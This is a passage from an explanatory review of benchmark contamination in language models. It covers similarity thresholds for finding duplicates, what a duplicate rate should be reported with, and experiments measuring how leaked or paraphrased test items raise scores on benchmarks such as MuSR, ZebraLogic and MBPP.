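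The effect would have been large for GSM8K. Suppose the 520 questions were sampled at random from the 7,473 in its training split. If 6% of them had a partner, a question in the full split would have about 0.9 partners on average. If those partners were spread at random, about 59% of the full split would have at least one. The comparison figure for AdvBench would then have been 59% instead of 6%, and the gap would have looked much smaller.

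Sampling also removes real repeats. If a GSM8K question has one near-copy in the training split, a random sample of 520 that includes the question will also include the copy only about 7% of the time. The 6% figure therefore means that 520 random GSM8K questions are mostly different from one another, but it doesn't establish that GSM8K is nearly free of repeats. It is the right figure for judging how much separate evidence a test of 520 items provides. For comparing whole datasets, the share of all pairs that reach the threshold is better, because random sampling doesn't change it on average.

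The result from a single sample also depends partly on chance. The two GSM8K samples gave 6% and 3.5% at the same threshold, and the difference could come from their sizes or from which questions were drawn. Drawing many samples and reporting the range would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Which comparisons survive

Comparisons often hold at thresholds where the absolute rates are meaningless. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, using reasoning traces, the working that some language models write out before answering. For 12 models, they measured the share of sentences in each trace whose cosine similarity with an earlier sentence in that trace exceeded a threshold. They repeated this at 21 thresholds, evenly spaced from 0 to 1.

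The researchers also read 100 traces per dataset and ranked the models by how repetitive the traces seemed. Their ranking agreed best with the measured one at thresholds between 0.70 and 0.85. They chose 0.85, the highest threshold at which the order of the 12 models was most stable. No ranking can hold across all thresholds, because nearly every sentence counts as a repeat at 0 and almost none does at 1, which makes the models hard to tell apart at both extremes.

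The table gives the rates at 0.85 for six of the models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests.

| Model | Maths | Science | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 4.3% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11.3% | 5.4% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 14.5% | 15.8% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.5% | 15.8% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.7% | 33.2% | 47.6% |
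| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 27.0% | 27.5% | 38.8% |

The rates for the same model vary a great deal between datasets, but the order of the 12 models is similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between datasets. Some closely ranked models do swap places. DeepSeek-R1 is more repetitive than its distilled version on maths, level with it on science and less repetitive on the puzzles. The most repetitive model is Kimi-K2-Thinking on maths and Qwen3-4B on the other two. Changing the threshold would probably also reorder closely ranked models first. On maths, for example, Gemma-3-27B scored 11.5% and Gemma-3-12B 11.3%, a gap too small to show which repeats itself more.

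A ranking can also be biased even if it is stable across thresholds. A late sentence in a long trace has more earlier sentences to match than one in a short trace, which is the dataset-size effect again. On maths, the models' average trace length and redundancy have a rank correlation of about 0.7, calculated from the published averages. Length does not fully explain the ranking, since the model with the longest traces ranks only sixth for redundancy. But it may explain part of it, and a threshold sweep would not reveal this because longer traces have more possible matches at every threshold.

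Changing the threshold can also reverse which of two datasets looks more repetitive, if they contain different kinds of repetition. A set with many exact copies and no looser matches has nearly the same duplicate rate at every threshold, while a set of loosely similar items has a high rate at 0.80 and zero at 0.95. Afsar found a similar pattern in tool descriptions, where UltraTool had the larger share of exact copies but BFCL v4 had far more near-copies after the exact copies were removed. Even when the order stays the same, the size of the gap can change. BFCL's rate was about six times that of real tools at a threshold of 0.70 and about twelve times at 0.85.

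### Rankings of models on a pruned benchmark

If a benchmark's builder deletes the flagged items, changing the threshold can also change which model ranks first. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, using the results of 66 models on four benchmarks. They linked each pair of prompts whose embeddings were close enough, then looked for the largest set of prompts with no links between them and compared the models' ranking on that set with their ranking on the full benchmark.

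One method uses a percentile as its threshold instead of a fixed score. At the 10th percentile, the closest 10% of all pairs count as redundant. At the 10th and 20th percentiles, the method removed 64% to 82% of the prompts, and the rank correlation with the full benchmark was still 0.97 to 0.98. At the 80th to 95th percentiles, the correlation fell to between 0.67 and 0.81.

With 66 models, a correlation of 0.97 corresponds to a typical move of four or five places in the ranking, and a correlation of 0.67 to a move of about 15. Mild pruning keeps the broad order but can change the order of neighbouring models.

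The result doesn't show that the deleted prompts were repeats. Random subsets of the same size gave rankings slightly closer to the full one on average, which suggests that the ranking stays stable mainly because the 66 models differ widely in ability. In a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, the closest 10% of pairs includes about 100 partners per prompt on average, too many for all of them to be true duplicates. Kjorvezir and colleagues also found that close prompts tend to share a subject and a level of difficulty but are not interchangeable.

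Percentile thresholds adjust to encoders whose scores fall in different ranges, but they can't measure how repetitive a dataset is. The 10th percentile flags 10% of the pairs in any benchmark, even one with no repeats.

### What to report with a rate

After testing a range of values, researchers have recommended cosine thresholds of 0.5 to 0.6 for programming problems, 0.70 for book prose, 0.85 for reasoning traces and 0.92 for claims from one sentence. Each study used its own texts and its own criterion for a good threshold. A reader can interpret a rate only if the study also reports the following.

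| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Score | The formula, any cleaning of the text beforehand and, for word overlap, the type and length of shingle |
| Encoder | The exact model, if the score uses embeddings |
| Unit | The text that is compared, such as a question alone or a question with its answer |
| Definition | Whether the rate counts items with a partner, surplus copies or pairs |
| Sweep | The same measure at several thresholds on both sides of the chosen one |
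| Reference set | The texts each item is compared with, their number and, ideally, the rate in a familiar dataset of equal size |
| Hand-checked pairs | How many pairs people labelled near the threshold, how they chose them and what rule they followed |

The encoder can matter more than the threshold. When *CREDENCE*'s developers replaced the encoder in the step that repairs a model's claims, the share of outputs that passed their automatic checks, which include the 0.92 rule, fell from 90% to 45%, though the final quality score did not change. Golchin and Wetter describe their definition, sweep and reference set in detail but don't name the encoder in their account of the check, so another team couldn't confidently apply their thresholds to a new dataset.

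*CREDENCE* defines its rate in three inconsistent ways. It describes the rate as counting every claim that matches at least one other, so a group of three similar claims counts as three. Its formula counts a claim only if a later one matches it, which gives two. According to the accompanying explanation, the group counts as one.

Jin and colleagues give a nearly complete report for the 200 queries in their test of dangerous capabilities. They specify the exact similarity score and how they cleaned the text, and they give the number of pairs, the size of each group and the highest similarity in the set, 0.974. They also list checks they did not run, such as a search for repeats in their separate bank of 3,773 knowledge questions.

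Their results at the two thresholds can't be compared directly, however, because they report 155 pairs at 0.50 but 38 redundant queries at 0.80. The group sizes imply that between 38 and 143 pairs reach 0.80, so the number of flagged pairs could have dropped by as little as 8% or as much as 75%.

When a paper uses a single threshold because it is customary, as *GSM-SEM* does with 0.85, readers have even less basis for judging the results. Hand-labelled pairs help most when the labelling rule is public. Nguyen and colleagues count a page re-released under a new reference number as an exact duplicate, and the same page with different redactions as a near-duplicate. A reporter interested in what a new redaction hides or reveals would reject some of those matches and calculate a precision below 28%.

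## What resemblance to training data does to test scores

An overlap rate gives the share of test items that match training text, but it doesn't show how much those matches raised a model's score. Some researchers sort test items by their similarity to the training data and check whether models do better on the similar ones. Others add copies of test items to the training data and measure the change in score. Sorting requires only an existing model and dataset, but a gap between similar and dissimilar items can have other causes. Adding copies isolates their effect, but researchers usually do this with small models and choose how many copies to add.

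### Splitting and sorting older datasets

In 2021, Elangovan and colleagues studied several datasets that researchers were using at the time to train small specialised models. One was AIMed, a set of sentences in which a model must decide whether two marked proteins interact. A sentence that names several proteins appears once for each pair, with only the markers changed. A sentence with five proteins therefore appears ten times, and a random split will almost certainly put versions of it in both the training and test data.

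AIMed has no separate test set, so researchers divide it into ten parts and test on each in turn after training on the other nine. Elangovan and colleagues compared a random division with one that kept all items from the same document together. The average similarity between a test item and its closest training item, measured by shared words, was 97% with the random division and 67% with the division by document. Measured by shared three-word sequences, it fell from 73% to 21%. The table gives each model's F1, which combines precision and recall in the same way as ROUGE-L's F.

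| Model | Random division | Division by document |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 71.7 | 58.7 |
| Convolutional network | 69.9 | 56.1 |
| BioBERT | 77.9 | 64.4 |

Every model scored 13 to 14 points lower on unfamiliar documents than on a random split, and the best score on unfamiliar documents was below the worst score on the random split. The comparison is fairly clean because both splits test every item once, so both scores cover the same items. However, the drop reflects everything that sentences from one document share, including topic and style, as well as repeated sentences. The lower scores are the relevant ones for someone who wants to run the model on new articles.

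For four other datasets, Elangovan and colleagues kept the official test set and grouped its items by how similar each was to the closest training item.

| Dataset and measure | Below 0.25 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.50–0.75 | 0.75 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC2GM, gene names (F1) | 74.5 | 82.4 | 87.1 | 78.5 |
| ChEMU, chemical names (F1) | – | 85.6 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| BC3ACT, articles on protein interactions (F1) | 56.4 | 59.9 | 63.0 | – |
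| BC3ACT (accuracy) | 85.8 | 78.8 | 77.5 | – |
| SST2, film reviews (accuracy) | 85.0 | 93.4 | 92.7 | 96.8 |

Scores mostly rise with similarity, with some exceptions. On BC2GM, the score drops in the top similarity band, which contains only 47 of the 5,000 test sentences. The drop comes mainly from six sentences whose exact text is also in the training data, and which the model had apparently not learned to label correctly even in training. When Elangovan and colleagues used four groups of equal size, the BC2GM scores rose steadily with similarity, from 75.4 to 85.9.

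Equal groups had the opposite effect on SST2, where accuracy was 92.8%, 93.2%, 94.1% and 92.9%, with no clear trend. The large gap between its lowest and highest bands had come from 1.1% and 3.5% of the sentences. (The similarity score behind these bands ignores words such as "not", so it also gave two reviews with opposite verdicts a perfect match.)

On BC3ACT, F1 goes up and accuracy goes down as test articles become more similar to the training data. Half of the training articles are positive, but only 17% of the test articles are, and the positive test articles are slightly more similar to the training data than the negative ones. The mix of classes therefore differs between similarity bands, which could change both scores without any memorisation.

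### Similar items may also be easier

The class mix is one example of a wider problem. A question can resemble the training data because it is common, and common questions are often easy. Many web pages state the capital of France, and a model would probably know it even if nobody had published that exact test question. In the search by Spiesberger and colleagues, the CodeForces problems with duplicates tended to be easier, so a model might do better on them even if it had seen none of the duplicates.

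Resemblance can also fail to help. In another study of older models, *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) compared benchmark examples with every document in two large training collections. Within each task, the examples that a model answered correctly were not consistently closer to any training document than those it got wrong. Across tasks, the correlation between the score and the examples' average highest cosine similarity to a training document never exceeded 0.26 in either direction and was never statistically significant.

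One experiment used posts from two web forums, one on bicycles and one on theoretical computer science. When the task was to identify the forum, translating the posts out of English made them less similar to the mostly English training data and lowered accuracy. When the task was instead to tell whether each post had gone up before or after noon, accuracy fell to chance, even though the texts were nearly as similar to the training data as before.

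Yauney and colleagues say they have not disproved a link between similarity and performance. Their models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and all the benchmarks may have been similar enough to the training data that the remaining differences didn't matter. *LMD3* (2024) disputes their conclusion and argues that the right measure of similarity can explain much of the variation in performance. The two positions are hard to compare because Yauney and colleagues found that the usual measures of similarity did not correlate with one another. Even if general resemblance has only a weak effect on performance, actual copies could still have a strong one.

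### Inserting test items during training

*Hubble* trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. Both models in a pair trained on the same text, except that one also received items from several benchmarks. *Hubble* inserted each item a randomly chosen number of times (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256), so items with many copies were on average no easier than those with none.

Even one copy of a test item in the training data could raise accuracy on that item. Accuracy on held-out items from the same benchmark mostly did not improve, and inserting paraphrases of MMLU questions did not help the model answer the originals. The same number of copies had less effect in a larger training set, and the effect could fade if the copies appeared only early in training.

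*Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) reports that more training data did not "dilute" the effect of leaked sentences from a speech-recognition test. The models still gave the leaked sentences higher probability, while sentences from the same source that had not leaked became less probable. This conflicts with *Hubble* less than it seems to, because an effect can shrink as the data grow without disappearing. The drop for sentences that had not leaked suggests that a leak could make a model slightly worse on unfamiliar sentences.

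Other experiments found that the benefit of a leak extends to paraphrases. In *CleanScore* (2026), researchers leaked GSM8K maths questions to four models, training each with four random seeds. Accuracy on unseen paraphrases rose, with a pooled interval of 12.5 to 26.0 percentage points. Maths problems may behave differently from MMLU's mostly factual questions, because a model can reuse a method when the wording changes. The training set-ups also differed, so the two results can't settle whether the benefit generally extends to paraphrases.

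The number of times a model passes over its training data matters too. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) studies models that learn from human ratings to score image captions. One such model had trained on 50.2% of the samples in one of its test sets. The paper compares a model retrained without the duplicated samples to a control that kept them but had the same amount of other data removed. The control's advantage on the duplicated test samples grew from 2.5 to 10.4 points as the number of passes increased, and it had no such advantage on the other samples. Both models were tested on the same samples, so the gap can't be due to the duplicated samples being easier.

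### Fine-tuning on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on semantic duplicates. They split each of three benchmarks into a "seen" and an "unseen" half, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 on duplicates of the seen half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the worked solutions for the training examples. As a control, they also tested Olmo 3 on a related benchmark to check whether it had improved more generally.

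The duplicates differed by benchmark.

- MuSR contains murder mysteries with two suspects, which a program generates from a tree of facts. The researchers wrote a new story from the same tree, or first changed details in the tree that did not affect the answer. Each half had 125 mysteries.
- ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles in which the solver works out from clues which features belong together. They paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues, or replaced whole categories, such as colours with shapes. Each half had 500 puzzles.
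- MBPP contains short Python exercises. They paraphrased the tasks and generated alternative solutions with a comment above each line of code. Each half had about 210 exercises.

They also fine-tuned the model on the corpus texts with the highest cosine similarity to the benchmark items. These texts were not duplicates. The table gives accuracy in percent. A dash means they gave one figure for the benchmark or did not report a result.

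| Training texts | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** | | | TrueDetective |
| No fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| **ZebraLogic** | | | ARC-Challenge |
| No fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
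| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Shuffled, substituted and paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP** | | | HumanEval |
| No fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves, whether the model trained on exact copies or on rewritten stories. Remembered answers can't explain the gain on the unseen half. Since the same program generated all the stories, the model seems to have learned how to solve this kind of mystery. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain that spreads within a benchmark, but not to related ones, "shallow generalization". They acknowledge that their evidence that the gain didn't spread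 to related benchmarks is weak here, because the model scored close to the 24% expected from guessing on the control and might have been unable to show an improvement there.

Part of the gain also came from the worked solutions. Accuracy on MuSR after three passes was 81% to 83% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them and 86% to 87% when Claude Opus 4.5 did.

Training on a true duplicate of a test example does not always raise the score, as results on ZebraLogic show. Paraphrasing kept every name and value in a puzzle, yet training on the paraphrases raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on the seen half and lowered it slightly on the unseen half. When all three changes were applied together, accuracy fell by more than 8 points on both halves. The researchers suspect that the rewritten puzzles and solutions were too different from the originals. Olmo 3 had also already trained on exact copies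 of about half the benchmark, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to it.

On MBPP, exact copies raised scores by 16.6 points on the seen half and by only 2.4 on the unseen half. Semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves by 7 to 9 points, but they raised scores even more on HumanEval, another set of Python tasks. That looks more like a real improvement at writing short programs than inflation.

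The MBPP result is also too uncertain to show that duplicates beat similar texts on unseen items. The difference is 4.8 points, and each score has a standard error of about 3.4. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 4.9. Testing both models on the same items may reduce this, but the reduction can't be calculated from the published figures.

### Four duplicates in 10,000 examples

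Training only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in practice, so Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed them with ordinary data. They had estimated that 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for an MBPP task were duplicates, which works out to 0.04%, or 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples.

They applied this rate to MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the data they searched. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates, four for each of the 125 mysteries in the seen half. A "clean" run used only ordinary examples, and another used 500 exact copies. The table gives accuracy in percent after ten passes over the data.

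| Model | Half | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half of the mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each gain was statistically significant. Exact copies let the two Qwen models answer nearly every seen mystery correctly. They also raised the Qwen models' accuracy on unseen mysteries about as much as semantic duplicates did, but they did not improve Olmo's.

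The Olmo gain is less certain than the other two. After five passes, the clean and contaminated runs were level on the unseen half. Part of the later gap came from the clean run falling from 57.4% to 51.0%, about what guessing between two suspects would give. The contaminated run ended only 5 points above the clean run's earlier score.

The share of MuSR stories in the training data was also larger than "4 in 10,000" suggests. That is the rate for one mystery, but all 125 had duplicates, so 5% of the training examples were MuSR stories. An unseen mystery has no duplicate of its own in the data, so its gain presumably depends on the 5%. Few benchmarks are likely to take up that much of a developer's data. The estimated rate looks high even for MBPP. Across the 257 tasks in the test set, it would mean that up to 10% of the corpus consists of MBPP duplicates, unless many texts duplicate several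 tasks at once. Spiesberger and colleagues consider the rate conservative, because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some duplicates. The experiment shows that a modest share of duplicates can raise held-out scores, but the 10 to 11 points are a poor estimate of the inflation in any released model.

### Why a similarity score can't measure inflation

In these experiments, the most similar texts were not always the ones that raised scores. Similar texts that were not duplicates brought no clear gain on MuSR or MBPP and lowered accuracy on ZebraLogic by 14 points. The ZebraLogic paraphrases barely helped, although they were true duplicates with the same names and values. Every gain on an unseen MuSR item came from stories that shared its design without duplicating it, so a search for duplicates of that item would not have flagged them.

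The MuSR comparison with similar texts has another weakness besides the low similarity of the closest corpus texts. The paper describes solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 only for the benchmark items and their duplicates. If the corpus texts kept their own answers, the two training sets differed in more than duplication. A better control would use new mysteries from the same program, solved by the same model, with no duplicates of any test item.

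A dataset builder can still use a threshold to collect candidates for a closer look. What it can't provide is the number of points to subtract from a score. If a share o of the test items have duplicates in the training data, each adding g points on average, and the other items gain h points from them, then

inflation = o × g + (1 − o) × h

A threshold sweep estimates only o, and does so imperfectly. The values of g and h depend on the task, the model and how it was trained. In the fine-tuning experiment on ZebraLogic, exact copies added 11.5 points to scores on seen items and 6.5 on unseen ones. At least 49.5% of the puzzles had an exact copy in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, so the formula predicts an inflation of about 9 points. But the model's score rose by only 4.5 points during that stage, from 28.4% to 32.9%. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused this rise.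 Even if the copies caused all of it, the predicted inflation would be about twice the actual effect.

They advise anyone reporting a score to add a control benchmark from the same field, one where the model scores well above chance. If the target score rises and the control doesn't, shallow generalization is a likely explanation. This check needs no similarity score and can reveal gains from texts that no search for duplicates would flag.

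### Deleting the overlap and scoring again

A common check is to delete the overlapping test items and see whether the score falls. This can mislead if those items are easier or harder than the rest. Suppose a model has memorised 150 of a test's 500 items and answers all of them correctly, along with 80% of the other 350. Deleting the memorised items lowers its score from 86% to 80%, but the right estimate of its ability on the full test depends on how it would have done on those 150 items without the leak.

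| Accuracy on the 150 items without a leak | Score on all 500 without a leak | Score with the leak | Score after deleting the 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (hard items) | 68% | 86% | 80% |
| 80% (typical items) | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| 95% (easy items) | 84.5% | 86% | 80% |

Deleting the leaked items gives a score of 80% however hard they were, but that score is correct only if they were as hard as the rest of the test. If they were harder, deletion removes only a third of the inflation. If they were easier, as the duplicated CodeForces problems tended to be, deletion lowers the score by 6 points, which is four times the true inflation.

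Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose a correction that keeps the leaked items and estimates how the model would have answered them. For each item, let c be the estimated probability that it leaked, p the estimated probability that the model would have answered it correctly without the leak, and y the actual result (1 if correct, 0 if not). The corrected score is the average of

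c × p + (1 − c) × y

An item's actual result counts if the item almost certainly didn't leak, and the estimate replaces it if the item almost certainly did. In the example with hard items, knowing exactly which items leaked and setting p to 0.4 for each of them would give the correct score, 68%.

Estimating c and p is difficult. For c, Wei and colleagues ask developers to insert some test items into the training data at random and record which ones. The developers can then check how the model behaves on items they know it was trained on. In tests on the *Hubble* models, about ten such items were enough to calibrate a simple detector. Detection was nearly perfect for items with 64 or 256 copies. For items with one copy, the detectors ranked a leaked item above a clean one only 52% to 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Estimating p took far more data. The method also needs the developer's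 cooperation, so outsiders can't apply it to a finished model.

The rule for deleting test questions can lower scores by itself. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, flagged a question if a model could reproduce one of its answer options. Under their "strong" definition, which also required a correct answer, they deleted 46.6% of MMLU, and the models' scores fell. Some scores rose when they deleted flagged questions whether or not the answer was correct.

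Removing flagged questions only when the model answered them correctly lowers its score even if no test data has leaked. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and a detector flags 400 at random. The model will have answered about 320 of those correctly. Deleting these 320 leaves 480 correct answers out of 680, and the score drops from 80% to 71%.

*Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) compares a model's score after deleting contaminated test items with its scores after deleting the same number of items at random. On a 300-question test, one model's score fell significantly more when the contaminated items were deleted, but the paper concludes that contamination had no major effect on its results overall. The comparison shows whether a drop is larger than chance would produce. It doesn't correct for difficulty, since random items are of average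 difficulty and the contaminated ones may not be.

A test can still be contaminated even if deleting the examples that resemble training data leaves its score unchanged. In the MuSR experiment with exact copies, training on copies of half the test raised the score from 66.0% to 87.6%. Deleting that half would lower the score only to 87.3%, leaving nearly all of the inflation, because the unseen half had gained as much as the seen half. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with brain scans in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*. Deleting the 28.8% of test images that had a near-identical image in training barely changed accuracy, but nearly all the test images they could trace still shared a patient with the training data.

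### When overlap is fair

Removing all overlap can also make a test less realistic, because people repeatedly ask language models the same things. Elangovan and colleagues note that a model with enough varied training data may do well in practice whether it memorises or generalises, and that the acceptable level of similarity depends on the task. A stronger version of the argument is that developers should include every common task in the training data, so that models rarely face unfamiliar ones.

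Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this is a legitimate aim, but say that developers who pursue it should state that their scores no longer measure performance on unseen problems. They also doubt that filling in between known examples, however well a model does it, is always as useful as handling something new.

Evaluators can resolve much of the disagreement by reporting accuracy on repeated and new items separately. Suppose a model scores 98% on test items with a duplicate in its training data and 60% on the rest, and 30% of the test items have such duplicates. The overall score is 71.4%. If only 10% of the questions in actual use are repeats, the model will answer about 64% correctly, and if 60% are, it will answer about 83%. A user can weight the two figures to match the expected questions, which a single score doesn't allow. This split has the same problems as the deletion check,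 because the repeated items may be easier and the model may do better on the new ones after training on related examples.

This defence of overlap also requires the repeats in the test to resemble those in use. People usually phrase a common question in a new way, and the model has to recognise it. A test item that leaked word for word, with its answer, requires much less of the model. Four exact copies of each mystery were enough for the Qwen models to score nearly perfectly on the seen half of MuSR, while the same models scored 66% and 75% on the unseen half.
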